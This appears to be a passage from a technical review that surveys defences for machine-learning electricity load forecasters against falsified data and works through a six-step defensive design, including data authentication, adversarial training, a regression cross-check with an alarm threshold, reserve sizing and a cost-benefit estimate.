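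*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) recommends authenticating and validating input data, and restricting which data can influence training. It also suggests removing the inputs that an attacker could exploit most, although this would make the model somewhat less accurate. The paper does not test these proposals on a forecaster.

Authentication is more useful if the operator also keeps a record of every reading as it first arrived. Shi's system stores a digital fingerprint of each window for its audit trail. With a fingerprint of each hourly reading, a program could check that the value for Monday noon is the same in Tuesday's window as in Monday's. An attacker would then have to use the same false value for a given hour in every window, a constraint that greatly reduced the damage in the traffic test by Su and colleagues. Nobody has tested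 this check as a defence, but it needs little computation and has few obvious drawbacks if it allows for genuine corrections to meter data.

Some evidence supports using simple models as a fallback. *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (2017) multiplied load records by random factors and compared four models. Support vector regression, which fits a curve while ignoring small errors, was the most robust, closely followed by ordinary linear regression, and both were more robust than a neural network. However, random factors are a much weaker attack than a perturbation computed for a particular model.

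Robust regression goes further by limiting the influence of false records on training. *Ensuring cyberattack resilient load forecasting* (2019) adapts a method by the statistician Peter Huber, which penalises an error $r$ by

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le k,\\ k|r|-k^2/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $k$ = 200 MW, a record that is wrong by 1,000 MW has only a fifth of the influence on the fitted model that it would have under ordinary least squares. The adapted method beat Huber's original in simulations. *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression*, by Jiao, Tang and colleagues, presents a related approach for attacks that escape detection. Such methods protect the fitted coefficients, but a false temperature at forecast time still changes the forecast.

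### A worked design for day-ahead load

The following design is for a grid like the one in the Swiss experiment, with a typical load of 8,000 MW and one forecast a day for unit commitment. The numbers are examples.

The first step, which rests on reasoning, is to list what an attacker can change. The temperature limit comes from the main Swiss tests, and an operator would set the other limits from local knowledge.

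| Input | Possible attack | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature forecasts for several cities | Alter the weather feed | 2.2 °C each, with changes in neighbouring cities at most 0.5 °C apart |
| All weather inputs | Block the feed | Any number of inputs |
| Load in the past 168 hours | Break into the operator's network | 100 MW, with one false value per hour |
| Hour, weekday and holidays | None, because the operator can check them | 0 |

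The second step, which rests on reasoning, is to protect the data. The operator authenticates the feeds, uses the median value from three weather services, and fills gaps from any service that still works. A program compares each new load window with the stored fingerprints.

**Step 3 is to train on realistic attacks, which has been partly tested.** Each training batch mixes clean examples, altered inputs within the limits above and blocked inputs. With one forecast a day, each load reading appears in seven successive windows, so PGD must add up the gradients from all seven before setting a false value. Heinrich and colleagues tested PGD training on wind forecasters, and Xu and Teng tested training on data with gaps. Zhou's *Research on adversarial attack and defense of photovoltaic power prediction* (2025) combined adversarial training with attack examples that are correlated over time.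 Nobody has tested the full combination, and it may reduce everyday accuracy more than any one part does.

**Step 4. Cross-check and fallback (reasoned).** A linear regression predicts the evening peak from the calendar, last week's load and the operator's own thermometers. It doesn't use the weather feed, so an attacker who controls only that feed can't change its prediction. If the neural forecast is much lower than the regression's, the operator plans for the higher of the two until someone finds the cause.

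The threshold determines how much this helps. Suppose the errors of the two models are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 150 and 300 MW. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{150^2+300^2} \approx 335 \text{ MW}.$$

An alarm set at twice this value, 671 MW, would go off falsely about eight times a year. It would catch 84 percent of attacks that lower the peak forecast by 1,000 MW, but only 31 percent of those that lower it by 500 MW. In practice, both models will make some of the same errors, which would narrow the normal gap between their forecasts and allow a lower threshold.

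**Step 5: sizing the reserve for the remaining errors (reasoned).** With a standard deviation of 150 MW in the forecast error, a reserve of 350 MW covers about 99 percent of ordinary shortfalls. Covering an undetected 500 MW attack as well would take 850 MW, or more than 10 percent of the load. Keeping that much capacity running every day would be expensive, so the operator might hold 350 MW on running generators and arrange the rest from gas turbines or neighbouring grids that can respond within the hour. The operator should set these amounts in megawatts rather than as a share of the forecast.

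**Step 6: attack the whole system and count the cost (parts tested separately).** Let $P$ be everything between the incoming data and the final forecast, including the middle value, the cross-check and the fallback. The test looks for the perturbation that costs the operator most:

$$\max_{\delta}\;K\big(u^*(P(x+\delta)),\,y\big) \quad \text{within the limits from step 1},$$

where $u^*$ is the generator schedule and $K$ its cost when the actual load is $y$. An attack that triggers the alarm gains little, because $P$ then returns the higher forecast. The test should include slow drifts, blocked feeds and attackers with only query access, and should compare the results with random noise and with no attack. Chen and colleagues simulated the cost of attacks on undefended forecasters, and Anand and Pappas tested attacks that avoid an alarm. None of the studies described so far combines the two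 for a defended load forecaster.

The operator can then weigh the everyday cost of the defence against the damage it prevents. If the defence raises the normal operating cost in the Swiss simulation by 0.5 percent, it costs about $3.2 million a year. If a successful attack would cut off 1,000 MW of demand for four hours, and each megawatt-hour not supplied costs customers $10,000, the loss would be $40 million. The defence would then pay for itself if it prevented one such attack every 12 years.
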